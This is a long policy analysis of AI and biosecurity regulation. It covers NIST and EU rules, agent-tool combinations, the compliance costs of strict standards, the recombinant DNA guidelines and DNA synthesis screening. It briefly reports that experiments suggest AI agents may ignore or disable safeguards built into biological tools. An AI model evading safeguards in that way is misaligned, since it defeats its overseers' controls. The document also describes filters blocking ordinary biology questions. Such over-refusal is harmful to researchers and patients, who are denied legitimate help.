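The 2023 order relied on the US standards institute NIST to say how companies should test their models. Until NIST did so, a company only had to describe any tests it had already run on whether its model made biological weapons easier to obtain. NIST published draft guidance on misuse in July 2024 and a second draft in January 2025, the month the order was revoked. In the drafts, NIST asks developers to anticipate misuse, measure the risk before release and keep monitoring afterwards, but lets each developer decide how much risk is acceptable. The guidance is voluntary, so developers can ignore it with little consequence, and without the order the government lost its power to demand test results based on it.

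The EU's code of practice has more force, because developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to Hopkins, its list of systemic risks includes biological attacks and accidents, and it states that a model could make them more frequent or more destructive. But companies still set their own criteria for acceptable risk, and the code's safety duties apply only to general-purpose models with systemic risk. Hopkins associates more destructive attacks mainly with biological models, so these duties do not cover most of the models that might make attacks more destructive.

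### Models that are dangerous only together

Most of these rules apply to one model at a time. A language model might be below every threshold because it cannot design a virus, and a biological model might seem safe because few people can operate it, yet the two together could do what neither could do alone. The agents that Lee and colleagues tested could already choose biological tools and begin to use them.

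The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (July 2026) recommends evaluating AI agents and biological tools in combination. It also suggests testing whether an agent can rebuild a restricted tool from published papers, or restore an ability that the developers removed. Safeguards built into individual tools are unlikely to be enough, because experiments suggest that agents may ignore or disable them. The brief therefore recommends that companies monitor what an agent does across several tools as well as what a user asks it.

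The forum describes its findings as preliminary and sets no threshold or standard test. The brief alone is too weak to stop anything, but it avoids one kind of excessive strictness by separating design tools from the many analytical tools that pose little risk. Turning it into a standard would be difficult. Ten language models and 50 biological tools make 500 pairs to test, and a new version of one language model adds another 50. A committee would have to choose a small set of representative tools and update it as better ones appear. The developer of a freely downloadable tool cannot control which agents people connect to it, so most of the testing would fall to the companies that run the agents.

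## What strict standards cost researchers, small developers and new entrants

A company that runs AI agents can spread the cost of safety testing over its paying customers, but a university group that gives away a protein model has no customers to charge. This difference affects *C*, the loss from a rule that turns out to be too strict. Much of the evidence on *C* for AI and biology consists of predictions, interviews and complaints. Some of the few published figures come from companies describing their own products.

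### How a fixed cost keeps people out

Suppose a standard requires an outside audit of every new biological AI model, and each audit costs $60,000. That is 15% of the annual budget of a university laboratory with $400,000, and 0.03% of the annual budget of a large company with $200 million. The laboratory spends a share of its budget 500 times as large to meet the same requirement. A cost that deters newcomers in this way is called an *entry barrier*.

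The company may even profit from the rule. If the audit costs it $60,000 but persuades one start-up to give up, and the company gains $500,000 a year from customers the start-up would have won, it has a reason to support the audit whether or not the audit makes anyone safer. *Regulatory capture* occurs when firms shape the rules that govern them to serve themselves. Roberts and Ziosi found that some large technology companies pay full-time specialists to work on standards committees, which gives them the means to do this. Even a delegate who sincerely considers her employer's procedures good practice will tend to write a standard that her employer already meets and a newcomer has to meet from scratch.

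Whether a rule keeps small groups out depends on who bears its costs as well as on how strict it is. A lenient rule that requires a long annual filing can exclude them, while a strict rule might not if the government provides free testing. Legislators often exempt small organisations, but this works badly for biological models because a small team can train a dangerous one cheaply. It would be safer to exempt models that pose little hazard, whoever built them, and to help small groups pay for testing the rest.

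### Managed access and the people who build on models

EBRC objected to managed access for today's biological models because the threats had not been defined and because it expected the cost to be prohibitive for most academic groups. A developer that keeps control of a model has to run servers for other people's work, build an interface and maintain it for years, and academics would probably get no extra money or staff for this. EBRC did not estimate the cost.

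*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, NTI, January 2026) used interviews to examine six organisations that had adopted or considered managed access. The smaller ones mentioned hosting fees, legal fees and the staff time needed to check users, while staff at US national laboratories were confident that they already had the computers, lawyers and procedures. Six cases cannot show what a typical laboratory would pay, but the contrast is what one would expect if the cost is largely fixed.

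Managed access also hinders scientists who want to improve a model. They often train it further on their own data, which normally requires its weights, and they may need its code to connect it to other tools. An interface that only returns answers prevents both. EBRC's example is AlphaFold3, which Google DeepMind described in *Nature* without releasing the code. Critics complained in an open letter that even the peer reviewers had not seen the code and users could submit only ten jobs a day. They warned that other scientists would waste time rebuilding the model, as some had already done with AlphaFold2.

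The dispute shows what users can lose when a model is closed. However, Google DeepMind chose to restrict AlphaFold3, so the case does not show how often a safety standard would close a model. The company now lets academics download the weights, according to Carter and Butchello.

Carter and Butchello also reply that a hosted model can reach more people than a downloadable one. Many biologists lack the computers or programming skill to run a model themselves, and some interfaces let users train a model further without seeing its weights. Their framework would leave the lowest-risk tools completely open. To download a tool at the next level, a user would need little more than a working email address and an institutional affiliation. Only the top level would require someone to check a specific project. Carter and Butchello expect fewer tools at the upper levels than at the lower ones.

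EBRC accepts that future models may need managed access and wants the Department of Energy's national laboratories to host them. Carter and Butchello want funders to offer free or cheap hosting to developers who follow the framework. Either arrangement would move much of the fixed cost from developers to the public. The two papers disagree mainly about whether current models are dangerous enough to justify managed access.

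### A record of every design

Another proposal would leave the models open and record how people use them. *Verifiable Audit Trails for AI-Enabled Biological Design Tools*, a RAND paper by Berke, Kilian and colleagues (June 2026), proposes that design software keep a signed record of how a user arrived at a sequence. In a scheme of this kind, each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the one before it, so an altered entry no longer matches the fingerprint stored in the next. A company that receives an order for DNA could then check where the design came from, which it cannot easily do now.

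Berke and colleagues consider the technology mature. They see greater obstacles in the lack of an organisation to run the shared system, the shortage of people to review the records, and the uneven burden a requirement would place on researchers. That burden would probably depend on the software a laboratory uses. A company that uses one commercial design platform could add the logging once, while an academic group that combines a dozen free programs, some no longer maintained, would have to modify or replace each one.

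DNA suppliers would also have to decide how to handle orders without a trail. Treating them as suspicious would delay harmless groups with old software, but ignoring the gap would let an attacker leave out the trail. Berke and colleagues recommend designing the governance before spending more on the technology, and starting with voluntary trials. A trial could test the prediction of an uneven burden by recording how many hours different kinds of laboratory spend on compliance.

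### When filters block ordinary biology

AI companies also impose strict rules of their own. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, filters passed most requests about biology and chemistry to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) attributed this to Anthropic's worries about well-resourced attackers and the model's growing ability to do real scientific work. It said the filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions.

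That figure covers all users and subjects, including programming, so it is not a false-positive rate for biologists. If 3% of sessions concerned biology and the filters caught all of them, the overall rate could still be below 5%.

Biologists soon complained. Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*, a newsletter post by an anonymous biologist, said the filters blocked questions about personal health and undergraduate coursework. The writer was more worried that the government would impose similar filters on every new model. Anthropic had withdrawn Fable 5 on 12 June after a US export-control order, and more complaints followed when it returned around the start of July. NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (2026) quotes Derya Unutmaz, a medical doctor, who posted a screenshot in which the model apparently declined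 to list the top ten unanswered questions in cancer research. Others showed it declining to answer questions about mitochondria.

Annoyed users choose which screenshots to post, so the screenshots cannot show how often the filters were wrong. But Anthropic confirmed the main complaint. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026), the company said it had intentionally launched the model with "almost all biology queries blocked". It said the alternative was to hold the model back from everyone for weeks or months, and defended the choice with the argument from unequal losses.

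The same announcement introduced narrower filters, which reduced biology-related diversions by about 85% in Anthropic's own tests. Anthropic did not report how many there were before, so the share of biology questions still diverted is unknown. If the old filters diverted 90 of every 100, the new ones would divert about 14, but if the old ones diverted 40, the new ones would divert six. Anthropic also did not report how many dangerous requests the new filters miss, so outsiders cannot tell how much protection it gave up.

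The improvement mostly helped people with everyday questions, such as patients trying to understand a laboratory result. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a less capable model, which by then was Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

A diverted user still gets an answer, so they lose only the difference in capability between the two models. Anthropic's claims suggest that this difference could be large. The company said its protein designers had accelerated parts of drug design about tenfold with Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards removed. This is a developer's claim about its own product, and it covers only parts of a long process. But if it is even roughly right, keeping the model from ordinary drug researchers slows their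 work considerably.

Anthropic relaxed its filters within two months of the launch, but only for questions it considered harmless. Professional biologists, whose ordinary work resembles the work the filters are meant to stop, had to wait for another solution.

### Who can pass the checks

The solution on offer is vetted access, which gives approved users a more capable model or one with fewer restrictions. OpenAI concedes in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers". The programme is for selected institutions that have service agreements with OpenAI, and the company considers their biosafety and security controls.

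Other programmes have different conditions. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* explains how to apply for the company's specialised biology model. Tarre (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* that the model was at first limited to qualified customers in the United States. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* describes a plan for academics and a separate programme, set up with the US government, for Anthropic's most capable models.

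| Programme | Who can apply | Who has difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's special access to less restricted services | Selected institutions with service agreements | Independent scientists, and small groups without formal biosafety controls |
| OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind | Organisations with business agreements, and laboratories at US universities through a separate plan | Individuals with only a subscription, and foreign university laboratories without a business agreement |
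| Anthropic's plan for scientists | Lead researchers at academic or non-profit institutions, who can add their laboratory members | Company researchers and independent scientists; even those admitted cannot use Fable for professional biology |
| Anthropic's programme for Mythos-class models | Life sciences professionals, with only the first participants enrolled by August 2026 | Anyone not yet admitted to a programme that began with few places |

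Relying on institutions makes sense for security because a university or drug company can confirm who somebody is and supervise the work, and it can lose its own access if an employee misuses the model. In June, Dario Amodei said that drug companies already have procedures for handling dangerous material, so "we can piggyback on those protocols", according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence*. A two-person start-up may have no such procedures for an AI company to rely on.

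Carter and Butchello's interviewees raised the same concern about biological models, that tests of legitimacy tend to favour established, wealthy institutions over new ones and over scientists in poorer countries. One interviewee wanted a person, rather than an automated check, to assess unusual applicants. That would be fairer but would cost the developer more. Another said that some scientists may be reluctant to identify themselves for fear that their research interests could make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation.

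Access has been widening. Anthropic has since introduced a Life Sciences Verification Program, which offers professionals several models with more permissive biology safeguards. In September it released Claude Mythos 5.1 through its vetted programmes, with safeguards designed to support life sciences work, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. Over-blocking may therefore be a temporary nuisance for a large drug company. A newcomer may wait longer, because it must first build a reputation without the tools that would help it do so.

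### When every laboratory has to assess its work

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, released in July 2026, bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, work that makes a biological agent more dangerous. It replaces earlier policies that relied largely on lists of pathogens and types of experiment. Researchers must now ask whether their work could produce any of seven outcomes, such as making an agent spread more easily or resist treatment, and whether serious harm to society could follow.

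Outcome criteria, like the tests that Pannu and colleagues recommended for AI models, do not depend on a list of pathogens, but they take more work to apply. With a list, a scientist who studies a harmless yeast only has to check whether it is listed. Under the new policy, every institution that receives federal money for life sciences must evaluate all its life sciences research, including work that others fund.

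A laboratory might alter which bacteria a bacteriophage can infect, hoping to treat infections. The policy defines biological agents to include viruses that harm any living organism, so the phage appears to qualify, and altering an agent's host range is one of the seven outcomes. The policy would probably still allow the project, because a phage that kills bacteria is unlikely to cause serious harm to society. But the lead scientist has to make that judgment and confirm it in writing before applying for federal money.

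Institutions that misjudge a project may lose their current funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years. According to an analysis on Mondaq (2026), they could also be liable under the False Claims Act, which punishes people who obtain government money through false statements. A federal review body may audit up to a quarter of all declarations that a project is not dangerous.

These penalties could discourage harmless work. Suppose a laboratory receives $400,000 a year in federal funding, so a five-year ban would cost it $2 million. Its lead scientist is considering a side experiment worth $15,000 to the laboratory. If she sees a 1% chance that someone will later call the experiment dangerous and impose the full ban, the expected loss is $20,000, which is more than the experiment is worth, so she drops it.

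The policy's rules on review panels are also hardest on small institutions. A panel needs at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflict of interest, whatever the institution's size. A college with six biologists, two of whom run the project under review, has only four left and must recruit outsiders. It is unclear how many colleges need a panel. One section of the policy requires one only where federally funded work could be dangerous, while another requires one at every institution that receives federal life sciences money. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes the broader requirement. Until agencies settle the question in their guidance, a cautious college has to prepare for a panel it may not need.

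Cobb notes that projects NIH flagged in June 2025 remain suspended until the agencies finish their guidance and review procedures, so scientists had already lost more than a year when the policy came out. Infectious disease experts also fear that the restrictions will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks, according to Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026). The policy allows faster review in a declared emergency, but research that would help in one may need to start years earlier.

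The policy is less strict for developers of biological AI models. It does not prohibit purely computational work unless the work involves a foreign country, institution or person the government has designated as a concern. Developers' institutions must still evaluate the work, because the definition of life sciences research includes bioinformatics. If a laboratory plans to make an agent that a model has designed, the ordinary restrictions apply. The White House must review the policy at least every four years, but the policy has no expiry date.

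### Why some firms want common rules

Strict rules can also save small organisations money if they replace many separate private requirements. Carter and Butchello found that organisations combining databases and tools from several sources had to comply with a different licence for each. One small foundation had spent considerable time and legal fees on its own arrangements. Several organisations wanted standard licences that everyone could use.

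Suppose a start-up needs eight restricted tools and each developer's checks take 15 hours of paperwork, for a total of 120 hours. A common check that took 30 hours and satisfied all eight developers would save 90 hours. EBRC cites All of Us, an NIH programme that links people's genomes to their medical records, as a working model. A scientist completes the screening and training once and can then start further projects without requesting access again. But an institution must sign a contract accepting responsibility for its users, so an independent scientist could still struggle to get access. The saving would also disappear if developers kept their own checks, since the start-up would then complete nine sets of paperwork instead of eight.

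A careful company may want a common rule for a different reason. If it filters alone, it can lose customers to rivals that don't, and an attacker can switch to those rivals too. While Fable 5 was refusing questions, one user quoted by NDTV Profit promoted a free AI service that would answer questions about cancer research and vaccines. If a filter costs a company 5% of its revenue when it acts alone but only 1% when every competitor has one, the company could sincerely support a law requiring a filter it would hesitate to adopt by itself. Some DNA synthesis companies have also asked for regulation.

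The anonymous biologist quotes Amodei's call for the government to have the power to block AI models that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, and thinks such calls invite overreach. A call for regulation is weak evidence of a company's motive, because a rule that restrains careless rivals may also keep out careful newcomers. The specific rules a company supports are better evidence. A company that mainly wants to stop dangerous releases has little reason to oppose free testing for small developers or quick approval for harmless models. If it opposes both, regulatory capture becomes a more plausible explanation.

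### Measuring the cost of stringency

The July policy does not estimate the cost of compliance. It requires annual reports on the projects the federal body reviews, but nobody has to record the hours scientists spend evaluating projects that turn out to be harmless. Agencies could ask a sample of institutions to record these hours for a year, then compare small colleges with large universities.

Filters would be easier to study. An independent laboratory could collect questions from working biologists, have experts label them as harmless or dangerous, and put the same questions to a model before and after each change. It would report how many harmless questions the filter blocked and how many dangerous ones it let through. Anthropic's August announcement gives neither figure. For vetted access, companies could publish how many people apply, how many they accept and how long the decision takes,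 by country and type of institution.

Abandoned research is the hardest loss to measure because an experiment that nobody proposes leaves no record. Researchers could compare how many grant applications are submitted in fields that a rule heavily affects and in fields it barely affects. If applications to study animal viruses fell by 20% after the July policy while those to study soil ecology held steady, the policy would be a likely cause, though a change in funding priorities could produce the same pattern.

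## Recombinant DNA rules: strict first, relaxed later

An overly strict rule does less harm if regulators can loosen it when they have more evidence. The US did this with its rules for recombinant DNA, the technique of moving genes from one species into the cells of another. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) imposed strict conditions in 1976, before anyone had shown that the technique was dangerous, and lifted most of them within about six years.

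### A pause and a conference

In 1971 several scientists worried about a plan to put DNA from SV40, a monkey tumour virus, into a bacterium that lives in the human intestine. The scientist who proposed the experiment postponed it, but the technique kept improving. In July 1974 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences, chaired by Paul Berg of Stanford University, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments until the hazards were better understood. The committee also asked the NIH to set up an advisory committee and called for an international conference.

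About 150 people from 15 countries attended that conference in February 1975 at Asilomar, California. According to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, they adopted two principles: scientists should make containment an essential part of an experiment's design, and its effectiveness should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. The participants knew their estimates were poor. *Exploring the Impact of Tensions in Stakeholder Norms* reports that they expected judgments of risk to be intuitive at first and wanted containment levels reassessed as knowledge improved. On these terms, they recommended that most experiments go ahead.

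The NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee met for the first time the next day, and the agency issued its guidelines in June 1976. *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*, a notice in the government's official journal, acknowledged that the guidelines were stricter than the recommendations scientists had agreed on at Asilomar.

### Two kinds of containment

The guidelines combined two kinds of protection. Physical containment kept organisms inside the laboratory. Talbot, in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, a 1983 article by an NIH official, describes its four levels:

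- **P1** was the standard of an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory.
- **P2** added safety cabinets for certain operations.
- **P3** also required air to flow inward through the whole laboratory.
- **P4** confined all work to airtight cabinets, which scientists reached into through glove ports.

Biological containment relied on organisms that were unlikely to survive if they escaped. At the lowest level, EK1, scientists used K-12, a harmless laboratory strain of the bacterium *E. coli*, with approved carriers for the foreign DNA. EK2 and EK3 required weaker versions of K-12, which might need nutrients that are scarce in nature or die in sunlight. The NIH had to approve data on how well these versions survived.

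The two kinds of containment reinforced each other. Suppose one bacterium in 10,000 escapes from a laboratory, and one in a million can survive outside. If the two chances are independent, one in ten billion would escape and survive.

The guidelines assigned each kind of experiment a physical and a biological containment level according to its supposed hazard, and banned some experiments. A committee could rank experiments this way without knowing the probability of harm, but if it overestimated the hazard of E. coli K-12, it would impose unnecessary precautions on most of the field.

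### Gathering evidence under the rules

*Trust in Science* quotes Philippe Kourilsky, who attended Asilomar, asking how anyone could discover the real hazards "without taking a minimum of risk". Containment was a partial answer because it let most experiments continue, so scientists kept learning about the technique while the rules were in force. A complete ban would have prevented much of that learning.

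*Impacts of Applied Genetics*, a 1981 study by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress, describes three developments in 1977 that persuaded many scientists they had overestimated the danger. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama concluded from experiments that *E. coli* K-12 carrying foreign DNA posed no danger to people. In June, experts on infectious disease met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and agreed that the feared hazards were unsubstantiated. Other researchers reported that genes also move naturally between simple and complex organisms, so the technique was less novel than people had assumed.

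Researchers also tested cloned viral DNA directly. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin at the NIH planned to insert the DNA of polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into K-12 and see whether the bacteria could infect mice. Opponents went to court, which refused to stop the experiment in March 1978, according to *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* by Donald Fredrickson, the NIH director at the time. The results, published in 1979, showed that the cloned DNA was far less infectious than the virus itself.

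This was strong evidence about one mouse virus but weaker evidence about others. The absence of illness among laboratory workers was also only partly reassuring, because the guidelines let each institution decide whether to monitor its staff's health. An epidemic would have been obvious, but a few mild infections could have gone unnoticed. Still, by 1983 scientists had made millions of recombinant DNA clones, and Talbot reported that nobody had demonstrated an actual hazard.

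### From a freeze to quarterly amendments

Fredrickson thought the guidelines clearly needed revision within six months of their release. The NIH had said it would revise them frequently but had not set up a procedure for doing so. Fredrickson writes that they remained "practically frozen" for two and a half years while the science advanced.

The advisory committee began work on a revision in January 1977 and published a proposal that September. After a public hearing, further expert meetings, a second proposal and a second hearing, the NIH issued the new rules in December 1978. The table shows the main changes from then on.

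| Date | Main changes |
|---|---|
| December 1978 | Lower containment for most experiments, exemptions for those thought least hazardous, and a procedure for later amendments |
| January 1980 | The lowest containment levels for most K-12 experiments, with fewer reports to the NIH |
| November 1980 | No federal registration or review of experiments whose containment level the guidelines already specified |
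| July 1981 | Exemption for K-12 experiments and a few similar systems |
| April 1982 | Simpler rules, still compulsory for institutions with NIH funding |

By early 1981, scientists could do about 85% of permitted experiments at the lowest containment levels, and about 97% needed no federal registration or review, according to the Office of Technology Assessment. Those figures predate the largest exemption, the July 1981 decision on K-12. About 80% of studies used K-12, according to *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson 1982), a briefing for Congress, so the decision probably exempted most of the field, though 80% is only a rough estimate of the share exempted. Cloning in K-12 is still exempt, except with DNA from microbes in the two highest risk groups, according to the University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* (2026).

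The new amendment procedure made these later changes much easier. Anyone could propose a change. The NIH published each proposal at least 30 days before a committee meeting, the committee debated it in public, and a federal official decided whether to adopt it. The NIH amended the guidelines about every three months. Each change had to present "no significant risk to health or the environment", so people who wanted to relax a rule had to show that relaxing it was safe.

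In 1981 the scientists Allan Campbell and David Baltimore proposed turning the guidelines into a voluntary code without penalties. After months of debate, the committee voted 17 to 3 for an alternative that kept the guidelines compulsory for institutions with NIH funding.

### What made relaxation possible

The NIH could amend the guidelines without asking Congress because they were conditions of its own grants. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, by Talbot's count, but none reached the floor of either chamber. If Congress had written the 1976 containment levels into law, relaxing them might have required another law.

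Revision was slow, however, even though the NIH, as a funder, was free to change its rules. The 1978 changes had to satisfy its parent department, environmental law and opponents who wanted more public involvement. The burden of relaxing a strict rule, *kS* in the earlier decision model, was high until the end of 1978 and much lower afterwards. The NIH was in charge throughout, and the difference was that it now had a procedure for revision and a committee that met regularly to use it. This is good evidence for including such a procedure in a standard from the start.

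The rules were also easier to change because the NIH funded most of the early American research and the other federal agencies adopted its guidelines. The field was small at first, but by 1983 thousands of laboratories around the world were using the technique. One amendment could still change the rules for most American scientists in the field.

The scientists restricted by the rules had the expertise and motivation to challenge them. They lobbied Congress against restrictive bills and circulated new findings, sometimes in draft, that suggested the research was safer than people had feared. They had little to gain from keeping the rules, unlike an established firm, which may defend an old standard because it has already invested in it. Because they wanted the rules relaxed, there was also reason to check their evidence carefully.

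Finally, much of the disagreement concerned a single strain of bacteria, K-12, which researchers could test. Once experts agreed that it was harmless, the NIH could relax the rules for most of the field. Fredrickson regretted that the molecular biologists who drafted the guidelines had not consulted more experts on infection, who already understood how unlikely K-12 was to cause an epidemic. Consulting them might have prevented some of the excess strictness without delaying the guidelines.

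### Delay, self-regulation and deliberate misuse

The strict rules slowed some research. While the United States prohibited cloning the hepatitis B virus, two European groups gained a lead of about a year. Some drug companies also had to wait while they built better containment facilities. The Office of Technology Assessment called the evidence on international competition scanty, and by 1981 it considered the rules' remaining burden reasonable.

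Scientists who had raised the alarm suffered for it too. According to Distillations, when a journalist asked Berg in 1977 whether he regretted speaking out, he said it had been right at the time but he did not know what he would do if he had to decide again. If raising a concern leads to years of restrictions and political conflict, the next scientist to notice a hazard may keep quiet.

Others objected that scientists were regulating themselves. At first, the advisory committee consisted entirely of scientists, some of whom worked with recombinant DNA. In August 1975, 48 biologists signed a petition that criticised a draft of the rules as weaker than the Asilomar agreement and called for broader membership. The committee gained two lay members in 1976. In 1978 the government expanded it to 25 voting members, at least six of whom had to come from fields such as law, public policy and public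 health. Each institution's review board also had to include people from outside. These changes reduced the conflict of interest but did not remove it, because the NIH's main purpose was still to promote biomedical research.

In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, handed the decision to outsiders. It halted research at the P3 and P4 levels while a board of residents studied the risks. The members, who included a nurse, a social worker and the owner of a heating oil business, had no stake in the research and knew nothing about recombinant DNA beforehand. After more than 75 hours of testimony, they reached much the same conclusion as the scientists and recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with a few extra restrictions.

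Enforcement was weak outside government-funded research. Companies could follow the guidelines voluntarily, which Patricia King, a lawyer on the committee, called "the worst of all possible worlds" because it gave their projects a stamp of approval without any power to control them. In funded research, the Office of Technology Assessment knew of only three violations. Scientists may have complied, or other violations may have gone undetected.

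Relaxing the rules also removed some useful checks. The committee once rejected a proposed experiment because a member happened to know that the species supplying the DNA could make a potent neurotoxin, which the application had not mentioned. By the end of 1980, almost no experiments received this kind of federal review.

The guidelines also applied to experiments based on the technique used, regardless of how hazardous each experiment was. They did not cover cell fusion, which can also combine genes from different species, even though the Office of Technology Assessment thought it carried similar but smaller risks. A compute threshold that misses small but dangerous biological models has the same weakness.

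The guidelines did little about deliberate misuse. In June 1982 the advisory committee decided not to add a ban on using recombinant DNA to develop biological weapons, because it thought the international treaty against such weapons already covered this (Johnson). But *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) points out that countries negotiated that treaty to restrain one another, while individual scientists organised Asilomar. Neither the treaty nor Asilomar was designed mainly to stop a lone attacker. Containment levels protect the public much better from accidental releases than from a scientist who wants to cause one.

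### Which conditions are missing for AI

The condition most clearly missing for AI is a hazard that researchers can test directly. *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI* (2024), which cites Asilomar as a precedent for governing biotechnology, finds that nobody has the data to calculate how much AI changes the probability of a biological attack. The paper argues that researchers should not create agents predicted to be highly pathogenic just to assess a model, because a small mistake could have large consequences. Testing with a mouse virus, as Rowe and Martin did to answer a question about cloned DNA, cannot show whether a model can design a human pandemic virus.

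The paper also argues that experts are unlikely to agree on harmless substitutes for such tests, because they have long disagreed about which results a scientist can reasonably anticipate. This may be too pessimistic, since scientists also disagreed about K-12 until they had better evidence. But K-12 was one strain that most of the field used, whereas biological AI models vary widely, so findings about one model would resolve much less of the disagreement.

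AI developers also lack a common funder. A condition on research grants could reach many university groups that build biological models, but not the companies behind the leading chatbots. An AI rule that had become too loose would also be harder to correct. If new evidence had shown K-12 to be dangerous, the NIH could have restored the old containment levels for future experiments. Restoring a restriction on an AI model does little once people have downloaded copies of it.

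A standing committee would be the easiest condition to reproduce. The Pathogen Data Board that Bloomfield and colleagues proposed could be one for biological data. The NIH's experience suggests that such a board should include experts on infection from the start and should have a working procedure for amending its rules before the first rules take effect.

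## DNA synthesis screening: a weak standard tightened over two decades

The rules for recombinant DNA began strict and loosened within about six years, while the rules for companies that sell synthetic DNA began as voluntary advice with large gaps and grew stricter. The US government did not adopt a version with independent checks until November 2026.

DNA synthesis companies make DNA to order. A customer sends a sequence as a text file, and the company builds the molecule and ships it. Nearly all orders are for ordinary research, but somebody could order parts of a dangerous virus, because many viral sequences are public. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, a strategy from a US think tank, calls synthetic DNA the most promising place to intervene, because an order shows what somebody wants and who wants it. The developer of a freely downloadable AI model can't see what its users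 want from it or who they are.

### How a supplier checks an order

Software first compares the order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. It looks for *sequences of concern*, the stretches of DNA or RNA that a screening standard requires suppliers to flag. The supplier also checks the customer's identity and whether the customer is on a list of banned buyers.

A vaccine laboratory may have good reason to order part of a dangerous virus, so an employee follows up on a match by checking the customer, the institution and the intended use before the company fills, delays or refuses the order. The company keeps a record so that investigators can later find out who bought a particular piece of DNA.

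Most of the work goes into resolving flags. Suppose one order in a million comes from an attacker, and the software flags 95% of dangerous orders and 1% of harmless ones. In a million orders, it would probably flag the attacker's, along with about 10,000 harmless ones. At half an hour per flag, resolving the harmless ones would take 5,000 hours of expert time. Software that flagged only 0.1% of harmless orders would reduce that to 500 hours, so suppliers care a great deal about how precisely a standard defines a sequence of concern.

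Gigi Gronvall of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told KBIA, a public radio station, that the cost of making genes keeps falling while screening costs are "kind of fixed". If screening costs $5 per order, it adds 1% to the price of a $500 gene but 5% to the price of a $100 gene. A supplier that skips screening can undercut its rivals by a larger percentage as gene prices fall.

### Voluntary checks in the 2000s

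In 2002 scientists showed they could make poliovirus chemically, without starting from a natural sample. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, report that private groups took the first steps against misuse and by the middle of the decade had developed screening software that suppliers could choose to use.

In 2006 the *Guardian* ordered a fragment of smallpox DNA. The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing* describes the episode and a meeting the FBI convened for people from government, universities and industry to discuss the risks of gene synthesis. The government had long had guidelines for recombinant DNA, but none for how suppliers should handle a suspicious order.

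Some specialists thought binding rules would be a mistake. *Double-Edged DNA*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, argued that regulations take a long time to write and are "hard to modify in response to rapid technological change". It recommended voluntary guidelines instead, with government policies to encourage suppliers to follow them. People made the same argument about AI, that rules risk lock-in, some 15 years later.

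Suppliers formed consortia, which bought or developed software for their members. The best known, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, wrote a common protocol for screening sequences and customers. The protocol did not bind suppliers outside the consortium, and an attacker needed only one such supplier.

### The 200-nucleotide rule

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) took less than 11 months to move the first federal guidance from draft to final version, compared with the three years that ISO now allows for a standard. HHS published the draft, *Screening Framework Guidance for Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA Providers* (2009), on 27 November and gave the public 60 days to comment. It received 22 responses and published the final version, *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA* (2010), on 13 October.

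The guidance recommended checking double-stranded DNA for any stretch of 200 nucleotides, the chemical letters of DNA, that matched a Select Agent more closely than it matched anything else. Select Agents are microbes and toxins that the United States regulates as dangerous.

Both choices kept false alarms down. Two organisms rarely share a sequence of even 50 nucleotides by coincidence, since there are about 10³⁰ possible sequences of that length, but a dangerous bacterium has inherited many of the same genes as its harmless relatives. A long stretch is more likely to contain a difference between them, and requiring the closest match excludes genes they share.

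The drawback was that many dangerous orders could meet the standard. Scientists who commented on the draft feared that sequences from microbes other than Select Agents might also be dangerous, according to a news report reposted by Pandemic Information News (2010). HHS answered that too little was known about those microbes to say which should arouse suspicion. The rules were also voluntary, and suppliers outside the United States made much of the custom DNA, according to the same report.

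HHS's guidance was reasonable in 2010. It standardised the part of the problem that experts understood, and a longer screening list based on guesswork would have burdened suppliers without much evidence that it made anyone safer. Its weakness became harder to defend as knowledge improved and the guidance stayed the same.

### Thirteen years until the next version

The industry updated its own protocol in 2017, the same year that Canadian researchers made public their work recreating horsepox virus with mail-order DNA. DiEuliis (2017) pointed out in *Options for Synthetic DNA Order Screening, Revisited* that an attacker who could build a virus from a published sequence would not need a natural sample. The controls on physical samples that the Select Agent rules had been written to provide would not stop such an attacker.

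HHS finished its revision in October 2023. According to *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, a page from ASPR, the HHS office responsible for the guidance, the new version covered more of the people who handle a sequence of concern. Suppliers and resellers were to verify every recipient, including the final user, and everyone who handled such a sequence was to record each transfer. It also covered manufacturers of *benchtop synthesizers*, machines that make DNA in a customer's own laboratory. A laboratory with one can make DNA without sending a supplier an order, so nobody outside the laboratory would see the request.

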